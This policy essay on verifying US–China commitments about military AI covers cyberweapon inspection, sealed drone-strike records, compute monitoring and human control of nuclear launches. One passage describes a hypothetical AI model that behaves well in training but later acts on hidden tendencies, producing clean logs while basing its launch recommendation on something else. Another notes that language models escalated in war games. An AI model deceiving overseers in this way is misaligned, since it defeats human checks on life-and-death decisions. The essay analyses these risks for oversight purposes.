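Inspecting a cyberweapon can make it useless, unlike counting a missile, because a cyberweapon often depends on a flaw that its target doesn't know about. Suppose China showed American inspectors a program that exploited a flaw in the control software of American power stations. The inspectors could tell the manufacturer, and the program would stop working wherever operators installed the manufacturer's fix. The inspectors might not need a copy of the program if they remembered where the flaw was.

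One proposed way round this is for states to compare their lists of flaws in encrypted form. *ExTRUST* (2023) describes a system that finds the flaws on more than one list without revealing the rest. The states could then have the shared flaws fixed, and each would lose only weapons that a rival also had. But the system can't prove that any list is complete, and participants could collude to manipulate the results, although the paper considers this unlikely in arms control.

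A government can also report a flaw to the software's maker without any agreement. EUNPDC (2026), a paper from a European network of disarmament researchers, treats such disclosure as a practical form of cyber disarmament that governments often carry out alone. Other countries can see the resulting fix, but not which flaws the government has kept to itself.

AI weakens both remedies. If a model can find new flaws on its own, a government that gives up its current list of flaws may soon have another. The promise would then have to cover the model itself. But an inspector who found such a model might be unable to tell whether it was a weapon, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders.

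### What partial checks could prove

For physical weapons, governments could limit features that an inspector can see. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the American think tank CNAS, suggests that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all armed small drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned whole classes of missiles instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. Inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts, which take longer to add than a line of code. An inspection would show that a drone was unarmed on the day of the visit, but soldiers can quickly strap a grenade to a small commercial drone. The ban would also require both countries to give up more than the drone promise does, since it would include weapons that people control. Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, but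 he doesn't expect the roughly 40 countries that already have armed drones to give them up.

Inspectors could instead examine the software of a few selected systems, which would show what was running on those machines at the time. To deal with later updates, CNAS suggests devices that continuously monitor for changes or hardware with the permitted code built in, but neither is ready for use. Continuous monitoring could also be dangerous, because an ordinary software improvement on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert and persuade the other side that the agreement had collapsed.

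The most detailed proposal checks human control after an attack instead of before it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, set out the original idea, and Altmann has since explained how it could work:

1. The ground station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the responsible commander. The drone separately records when it fired.
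2. Software computes a hash of each recording. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it.
3. The armed forces keep the recordings, while an international organization collects the hashes.
4. Months later, when the recordings no longer have much military value, the organization asks for some of them, either at random or because an attack looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

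If the hash codes match, nobody has altered the recording since the hash was made. The recorded times should also show that the command came before the shot. Armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible.

This could produce good evidence about a particular strike, but an army might leave a strike out of the records or fake a video before computing the hash. Altmann says researchers still need to study such cheating systematically. He suggests that inspectors look for reactions too fast for a person, or for more groups of drones than the available operators could plausibly control. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would be enough to deter states from cheating. That seems plausible for a long war, but in a short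 war over Taiwan, a government might accept being caught a year later if cheating helped it win.

The records also can't show that a person made a good decision. In February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, killing 168 people by Iran's count. The likely cause was outdated data in an AI targeting system that still listed the site as a military compound, according to a Military Times investigation cited in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). A person could have approved that strike without breaking the promise, though records like Altmann's would at least show what that person had been told.

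Specialists from both countries could also jointly test a system by running it through agreed situations to see whether it ever fired without approval. They would learn how one version behaved in those situations, but not whether the armed forces used the same version. A hash of the tested software would help if inspectors could later compare it with a hash of the software on deployed drones.

Testing would prove less about a nuclear command system, because nobody can recreate the confusion of a real alert. Fujimoto and Benz add that an AI model may behave well in training while keeping tendencies that appear later, as researchers have found in experiments. They imagine a launch system whose logs show every authentication in order while the model bases its recommendation on something else. An inspector who read only the logs would miss this. No such case is known.

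### Is political will the real obstacle?

A 2026 article in the German magazine IPG-Journal argues that technical problems matter less than a lack of political will. Many people once doubted that nuclear limits could be verified either, it says, and inspectors never saw a whole arsenal. Under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, the two countries exchanged data and opened only part of their forces to inspection. Governments could likewise hand over for testing only the AI models and data sets most likely to be dangerous. Independent laboratories could assess weaknesses in important networks, and the article attributes the lack of such laboratories to distrust between the great powers.

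The history gives this argument a good deal of support. Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Inspectors' instruments did not get worse between those decades, so politics must explain much of the change. Governments also leave existing powers unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that nobody has ever carried one out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, with lack of political will and loss of privacy as the likely barriers.

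But New START is a weaker precedent than it looks. It covered only long-range weapons, but each side had to declare all of them, and the visiting inspectors chose which missile to check. If one missile in ten had carried extra warheads, inspectors who checked ten at random would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognized any violation they saw. If they recognized forbidden software only one time in twenty, their chance would fall to about 5 percent. And if each government chose which AI models to hand over, as the article suggests, it could leave out the ones that broke the rules.

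The article's own example points to the same problem. In 2018 the Chinese company Huawei, which wanted to sell 5G equipment in Britain, agreed to let British security agencies review its technology. Many European countries still rejected its equipment, for what the article calls political reasons. But there was also a technical problem. Although Huawei had every reason to cooperate, the board overseeing the British review said that year that it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the reviewers couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

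The Cold War offers a better test, because the same two governments negotiated over different technologies at the same time. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II on missiles but made little progress on anti-satellite weapons. Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon, and Washington couldn't work out how to prove that it was harmless. In the late 1980s the two governments agreed on detailed missile inspections, while another round of satellite talks failed. American officials wanted satellite inspections too, but wouldn't accept what Soviet inspectors might learn from them. The two governments evidently had enough political will to agree on missiles, and Vaynman and Volpe reasonably conclude that the technology explains much of the difference in outcome.

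The political-will argument is strongest for the drone promise. Altmann calls political will the main problem. If Washington and Beijing wanted to show each other that people approved their strikes, they could start keeping sealed records with mostly existing software. The evidence would be incomplete, but it might be enough for two governments that also had other ways to spot large-scale cheating.

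Inspection works much less well for cyberweapons. The riskiest system loses its value when the other side sees it, so a government willing to reveal it might as well give it up. Even two governments that wanted to prove they had no such weapon couldn't search every disk that might hold a copy. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* quotes a researcher named Pleil, who would ban certain actions instead of the tools because experts see no chance of verifying limits on the tools. An accused government might also want to show that it had not taken part in an attack, and Thomas Reinhold has worked on technical ways to make such a denial plausible. Neither approach would verify a promise to hold no cyberweapons.

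Verifying the launch promise would require access that New START never gave. Its inspectors counted warheads on missiles but did not trace how a warning travels from a radar to a president. The riskiest system is also the one each country relies on to deter a nuclear attack, so even a friendly government might refuse to open it to inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states cannot verify limits on a technology, they should try to manage behaviour instead, although they could then respond only after the damage was done. Governments might accept that delay for a drone strike, but not for a nuclear launch.

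## Monitoring computing power: what it could prove and what it could not

The software that decides when a drone fires can fit on a memory card, which makes it easy to hide, but the largest AI models are trained in data centers that satellites can photograph. Many proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore start with compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

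### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Under an executive order of 2023, American companies had to report models above this size to their government, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but training typically achieves only about 40 percent of that, partly because the chips have to wait for data from one another. The run then takes

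10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site draws 150 megawatts (MW), about as much as 120,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so the site also needs a large cooling plant.

These traces fade as sites get smaller. The table uses findings from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, to show what an outsider might see of runs that each last 29 days. (They use a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 chips.)

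| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Visibility if nobody tries to hide the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 150 MW | A large industrial site |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 15 MW | Satellites can usually find it by its cooling plant |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | The cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 10^23 | 100 | 0.15 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would forbid training above a set size, which is 10^24 in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The strictest limit would therefore apply to sites that satellites can hardly pick out.

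AI chips are easier to follow than most goods because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors. Other inputs to AI, such as algorithms and data, are much less visible. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint.

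*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is optimistic about verification for a related reason. It argues that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few ties to the rest of the economy. That would put it in the opposite corner of Vaynman and Volpe's grid from the "dead zone". This may be true of a single giant government project, but companies now train large models in data centres that also serve customers, and Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may do intelligence analysis and military work. Inspectors could easily recognize such a site but could still learn too much inside it.

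### Finding the chips

Satellites can photograph data centres without the host country's permission. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed every site below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A deliberately hidden site would be harder to find, and they think even one with 100,000 chips can't be ruled out completely.

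Public records help too. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but ownership doesn't always reveal where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the example run needs.

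*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Each government would declare its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would check that a random sample of the chips was there, and cameras would watch for any being removed. New chips would be registered at the factory. The paper estimates that a register of owners and locations could be ready in less than a year. It would need no new technology, but governments would have to let inspectors in.

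The United States and China would give up different things by disclosing their computing power. China would have to list any chips that had reached it in breach of American export controls, as well as the output of its own factories, and American officials could use both to tighten the controls. The main bottlenecks in the supply chain are in the United States and places friendly to it. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a system for tracking chips was an export control under another name.

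### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to know how the owner uses them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the known data centres do anything they didn't declare?
4. Are there data centres that nobody declared?

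A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so good answers to three of the questions don't make up for a poor answer to the fourth.

The usual approach to the third question is to account for chip hours. A site has a fixed number of chips, and each can run for only a fixed number of hours in a given period. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for nearly all of those hours, too few remain for a large hidden run.

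A power meter could help inspectors check an operator's declared computing, because it sits outside the chips and the operator's software can't alter its reading. But one reading can fit very different amounts of calculation, because the energy a calculation uses depends on its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this method on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under tight restrictions, the hidden share could be no more than 5.9 percent.

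Even 5.9 percent is a lot of computing at a big site. At full speed, 100,000 H100-class chips could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the A100 result carried over to these chips, the unexplained part could be as much as 1.9 × 10^26 operations, or nearly two runs of the size in the example, though a real cheat might hide less. But Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator could hide at least 41 percent without the extra restrictions, so a power meter is useful mainly as a supplement to other evidence.

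Re-running declared work may not reproduce the original result exactly, because AI chips do many rough calculations at once and the same job can give slightly different results each time. A cheat could blame a suspicious difference on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) presents a way to reproduce a running model's output exactly, with little loss of speed. This removes noise as an excuse when the declared work is running a model, but not when it is training one.

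Another source of evidence is the data that passes through a site's cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a small device called a network tap on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. A working paper, Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds this into a full design:

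1. The taps compute a hash of the data, like the hashes in Altmann's proposal for recording drone strikes. The inspecting side receives the hashes and the operator keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed computing facility.
3. Machines that each side supplied re-run the work and compare their results.
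4. Only an answer in a format that both sides have agreed on leaves the facility.

Neither government would have to trust the other's chips, and the confidential data would never leave the site. If 1 percent of the records were false, inspectors who checked 300 records at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the equipment for the example site would cost less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. These are targets for a system that nobody has built. In the working paper, Cankaya asks readers to find flaws in the design before anyone tries to break the system in a laboratory.

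A mismatch would also need an explanation, since it could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. An operator that could always blame a malfunction would risk little by cheating, but the agreement would soon collapse if the other government treated every malfunction as a breach. Cankaya suggests testing the system in advance to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on steps for investigating the rest.

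Some proposals would restrict what chips can do instead of monitoring them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to anything outside it. Such a group could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables, which seems much easier to accept than letting them check the code. According to the paper, this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

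### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could also record its own use and sign the record with a secret key stored inside it, a method called hardware attestation. This depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Nvidia and Google in the United States and Huawei in China have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

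Attestation could also reveal a chip's rough location. The chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response would prove that the chip was nearby. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device respond in the chip's place.

The harder problem for rival governments is trusting the manufacturer. Beijing would have to trust American-designed chips to report American compliance accurately, and Washington would have to trust Huawei's chips to report China's. In June 2026, Cankaya still regarded it as an unsolved problem to prove that nobody had tampered with an advanced chip during production. The design with network taps therefore relies on machines from both sides.

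The estimates for the register and the last two rows in this table come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which dates them to November 2024. The row on staff draws on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | In use | They see buildings, not calculations |
| Chip register with inspections | Less than a year | Governments must open their sites |
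| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Little preparation | They depend on how loyal the staff are to a cheat |
| Network taps with re-running | A design in June 2026 | Undeclared sites have no taps |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | One to two years, plus a year to produce and fit | Either side could build in a secret way round it |
| Secure features in new chips | At least two years, then more than a year to replace old chips | Each side must trust the manufacturer |

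*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent "layers" of verification: features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. It suggests that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that several together would cover one another's gaps. For now, the paper says, a determined state could probably get round the technical layers. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, but they would probably work least well in a secret military programme with a small, loyal staff.

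### Hidden sites, split runs and better algorithms

A government that wanted to break an agreement could train its model at an undeclared site, or split the training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitoring might therefore have to cover data centres with only about 5,000 chips. Daley treats split runs as an accounting problem, because someone has to add up the parts across companies and countries. So an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need help from other governments that host the chips.

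More efficient algorithms can make a compute threshold ineffective even if neither government cheats. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year (an invented rate). A training run that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after a little over three years and 10^24 after less than seven. By then the site would need 1,000 chips instead of 100,000, and its cooling plant would look like a hotel's. The governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller sites.

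A model can also gain abilities without a new training run, for example when its operators let it reason for longer before it answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no agreement could keep a given level of ability out of reach indefinitely. It presents monitoring as a way to watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before others can build models with the same abilities.

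### Daley's feedback loop

Daley considers a fairly modest hypothetical deal between the United States and China. Both could keep developing AI, but neither could carry out a training run above a certain size without declaring it in advance and accepting monitoring. Companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a jointly run technical office would compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the office could ask for access to a site under agreed conditions.

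He assumes that both governments value early warning enough to accept some monitoring, which a government that expected a lasting lead might not. Even then, he thinks, the obstacles that Coe and Vaynman and Gallagher describe could feed one another. Suppose the agreement covers a Chinese site with 100,000 chips and sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP:

1. China fears espionage, so it supplies monthly totals instead of hourly records.
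2. The technical office can explain only 90 percent of the chips' time. The other 10 percent is equivalent to 10,000 chips, which could complete an undeclared run in about nine and a half months.
3. American senators say that 90 percent isn't good enough and demand 99 percent. A hidden run in the remaining 1 percent would take almost eight years.
4. To reach 99 percent, the office needs hourly records and network data. These could show how fast a Chinese company runs its experiments, how often its chips fail and which sites do military work. China now has more reason to refuse than it had at the start.

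Better software might reduce the doubt in step 2, but it would also reveal more secrets, as Vaynman warned about AI in inspections. Daley adds that China would have to consider what future software could extract from stored records.

This account of how talks could fail is persuasive, but the loop doesn't have to continue. In the test-ban talks, the Americans lowered their demand for inspections several times. In the invented example, senators would gain little by raising the standard from 99 to 99.9 percent, because few governments would wait eight years to train one model. If the threshold were lowered to 10^24 FLOP, senators would have more reason to raise the standard, because the same 1 percent would be enough for a hidden run every month.

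Monitoring would also have to detect a training run in time. Daley notes that an agreement provides no warning if the other side learns of a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model. The example run takes 29 days, so records delivered every three months could arrive two months after it ended. Monitoring would have to continue during training, and the two sides would need a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance.

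### Separating the evidence from the secrets

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". An inspection system is filterable if it can separate its finding on compliance from everything else it might reveal, and if the inspected country can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they weren't supposed to see would not qualify. Designers would have to state what could leak, test whether someone could learn more by asking many questions or combining the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone could keep the records.

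Cankaya's sealed facility attempts this by releasing only an agreed answer. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes another attempt, in which an AI model inside secure hardware examines confidential material such as source code and answers an outsider's questions. The system limits the number of questions, which keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, or ten characters of ordinary text. The coordinates of a building take only about 43 bits, so even a leak this small could matter if an inspector could choose what it contained.

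Daley also cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which showed that researchers could measure and reduce leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He stresses that this work doesn't show that a whole agreement could protect secrets from a hostile state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing government or company secrets.

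Filterability would help with step 1 of the loop, because China could supply more detailed records if it knew that only a narrow answer would leave the site. It couldn't stop American spies from collecting the same information elsewhere, or settle whether 99 percent was enough. To help answer that second question, Daley suggests that specialists trusted by both governments test the system against agreed kinds of cheating and publish how uncertain the results are. Opponents could still object, but they would have to dispute the published measurements.

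The two countries could begin such tests before they had a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing, and Daley suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

### Why most military AI would escape notice

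All of this applies to very large models, which many military systems don't need. Suppose that training a program to recognize tanks in drone footage takes 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the example run. One H100-class chip could do it in about three days while using less power than many electric kettles. Satellites would not detect it, and inspectors who had accounted for 99.9 percent of a large site's computing time would still have missed it. The finished program could run on a small chip inside the drone.

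*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and it acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Extending the checks to small systems would require inspecting far more computers, including ordinary consumer equipment.

Large general-purpose models have military uses, such as sorting intelligence reports. A duty to declare large training runs could reveal that a new model was coming, but an army could adapt the finished model with a small fraction of the original compute. Cankaya makes a similar point about relying on total FLOP, which reveals little about a model's purpose. To find forbidden uses of a permitted model, inspectors would need evidence about each job the chips performed, and a military headquarters would be especially unlikely to let them collect it.

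Compute monitoring would do almost nothing to verify a promise that a person approves every drone strike. It also couldn't show whether a president's adviser consulted an AI model during a nuclear alert, because one conversation uses very little compute. It could help more with limits on AI-run cyberattacks if the most capable hacking models continued to come from the largest training runs. Even then, the other government would learn from a declared training run only that a more capable model might be coming.

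## Nuclear command: keeping the decision to launch with people

The most specific statement American and Chinese leaders have made together about military AI concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. They made it without any way to check whether either country follows it, and monitoring computing power would not provide one.

### The Lima statement

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, asked China and Russia to declare that only people, not AI, would make decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already done so, according to a Reuters report by Torode, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary echoed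 this, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). Both governments are therefore on record, which is not the case with Bessent's account of Shenzhen.

Biden's former adviser Jake Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) explains that Beijing is wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing, China would visibly depart from Russia's position.

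Accounts differ on how much the May 2024 Geneva meeting contributed to the statement. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, traces the statement to that meeting, but BusinessLIVE reports that the Geneva talks probably didn't touch on nuclear decisions. If Sullivan's timing is right, the negotiation began before Geneva, so the meeting could have been only one stage of it.

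The two leaders also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China had used that phrase in a position paper at the United Nations in 2021, so each government seems to have got a sentence it wanted.

The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons is narrower than American policy was at the time. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover radar operators, intelligence analysts and the staff who draw up a president's options. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not early warning, targeting or advice to leaders.

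### From the sensor to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. American NC3 is the best documented. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre.

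Suppose an American satellite detects a burst of heat in western China that looks like a missile leaving its silo. A long-range missile would take about half an hour to arrive, so a person or a machine has to decide quickly whether the heat came from one.

AI could compare the heat with that of earlier launches faster than an officer could, which might give leaders more time to think. But it could also report an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), another SIPRI study, describes the best-known false positive. In September 1983, a partly automated Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than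 the five missiles on his screen.

Even very accurate software would raise mostly false alarms in peacetime, because real attacks are so unlikely. Suppose it checks for an attack every hour, wrongly reports an attack in one of every 100,000 checks, and catches 99 percent of real attacks. (All figures here are invented.) It would raise a false alarm about once every eleven years. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, only about one alarm in ninety would be real. In a month-long crisis with a one-in-twenty chance of attack, about seven alarms in eight would be real. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so to add any protection, the officer has to judge the political situation as well as the signal, as Petrov did, rather than simply trust the machine.

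Analysts next combine the alarm with other information, such as whether Chinese bombers have left their bases. Some of this information comes from ordinary intelligence systems outside NC3, and Shanahan worries that leaders may not know when AI has shaped it. For example, a program might mistake fuel trucks in drone footage for missile launchers. A language model could then repeat the mistake in a summary, and an officer could repeat it in a briefing. The president might hear what sounds like confirmation of the satellite's alarm.

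Military planners also prepare lists of targets and options for a response. AI could update these plans as China's mobile missile launchers moved, but if China knew this, it would have more reason to fear losing those missiles in a first strike. Daryl Kimball (2026), head of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, adds in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that software might give commanders a menu of responses that leaves out more creative ones.

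The president then consults advisers, perhaps for only a few minutes. A language model could summarize the evidence and recommend a response. But there have been few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data to train it on. Su and colleagues report that in several studies and war games, language models contributed to escalation. Those were simulations, and a system built for this purpose might behave differently. The pressure of a real alert would also strengthen automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement.

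The decision that the Lima statement covers comes only at this point, when the president chooses whether to launch. If he orders a launch, the system has to authenticate the order and send it to the crews. AI could route the message around damaged links or look for intruders on the network, but a fault could delay a valid order or, much worse, pass on a false one.

A president could therefore keep the Lima pledge and still launch by mistake if several programs wrongly indicated that an attack was under way and he and his advisers believed them.

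### Why the pledge needed no verification

Neither leader wants software to start a nuclear war on his behalf. If China automated its launch decision, the United States would be in more danger, but the United States would not become safer by automating its own. Keeping the decision with people therefore serves each government's interest, and the pledge to do so doesn't depend on detecting cheating.

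Xi also has a political reason to keep control of the launch decision. He is unlikely to give a computer program a decision that he doesn't want his generals to make. According to a study that Saalman cites, orders in a nuclear campaign would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands.

A government might be more tempted to automate the decision to launch if it expected a first strike to kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure a retaliatory order would still go out, though most accounts say officers in a bunker had to take the last step. China has some reason to worry about a first strike. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than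 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. In 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that American progress in tracking mobile launchers had made both China and Russia more worried about their ability to retaliate.

Su and colleagues warn that such fears could push a state towards launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. Chinese leaders could adopt this policy and still make the final decision themselves, but they would have only minutes to decide and would depend more on software for information about what was happening.

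The obvious objection to the pledge is that it restrains neither government, since both would have kept the launch decision with people even if Biden and Xi had never met in Lima. Sullivan acknowledges that the statement may look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control on Biden's National Security Council, recalls some American nuclear specialists asking why they should take on AI when they already had so many other problems.

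Sullivan replies that the statement showed the two countries could manage a risk together while competing. Now that both leaders have said that people must control the decision to launch, American officials can also ask harder questions, such as when that decision begins and whether a president controls it if he has seen only a machine's account of the evidence. Beijing can't easily dismiss these questions as purely American concerns, because Xi accepted the principle behind them.

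The objection is right about conduct, since nothing suggests that either military changed a plan because of the statement. The statement is useful in later talks, as the reply says, but so far mainly researchers have used it that way. The launch decision is also easier to agree on than any step before it, because faster warning and better targeting offer a military advantage.

### Where the two governments stand

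The Trump administration has not publicly disowned the Lima principle, but it did not repeat the wording in its September 2026 fact sheet. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to people. Congress has also written the principle into law. According to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*, the 2025 defence act bars AI from compromising nuclear safeguards or the principle of keeping a "human-in-the-loop".

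The status of the wider 2022 promise, which covered "informing" the decision, is less clear. Saalman noted in February 2026 that the administration had published no nuclear posture review in 2025. The United States had also voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that December. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including any that used AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, Britain and France also voted against it, but China did not.

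The American vote suggests that agreement on having people decide whether to launch doesn't extend easily to the whole command system. It doesn't show that Washington had abandoned the narrower principle, since Britain and France voted the same way after making their own pledges.

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 changed the principle in two ways. He says in *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Major military actions would include a nuclear launch, so this is broader than the Lima statement. But he asked only that a person be "involved", which is weaker than control because a duty officer who passed on a machine's order would be involved.

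China's wording has also become more general. Its November 2025 arms-control white paper called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman treats this as a step back from Lima and a sign that China's position could change. A less worrying explanation is that China returned to the kind of wording it had used since 2021, which could still include nuclear weapons.

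At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He was talking about developing AI in general, so he neither repeated nor withdrew the nuclear pledge. Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, came closer to addressing what the Lima statement leaves out when he objected in March to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", as quoted in TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. His objection could apply to warning and advice, but he was criticizing the United States and didn't say how much influence would be excessive.

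Days before Xi's September visit, two Democratic lawmakers, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, urged Trump to get Xi to promise human control over nuclear launches. Xi had affirmed almost the same thing to Biden less than two years earlier. The lawmakers may have wanted Xi to give the promise directly to Trump.

Much less is known about what either military has installed. Saalman found signs that the United States has introduced AI, or may be doing so, in fault diagnosis, maintenance planning and stockpile management. For China, she lists radars, early-warning platforms, bombers and the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. She had to rely heavily on technical journals, industry reports and the press, especially for China. "AI" in such sources can mean anything from a guidance program to a language model, so her lists don't show that AI helps decide on a launch in either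 country.

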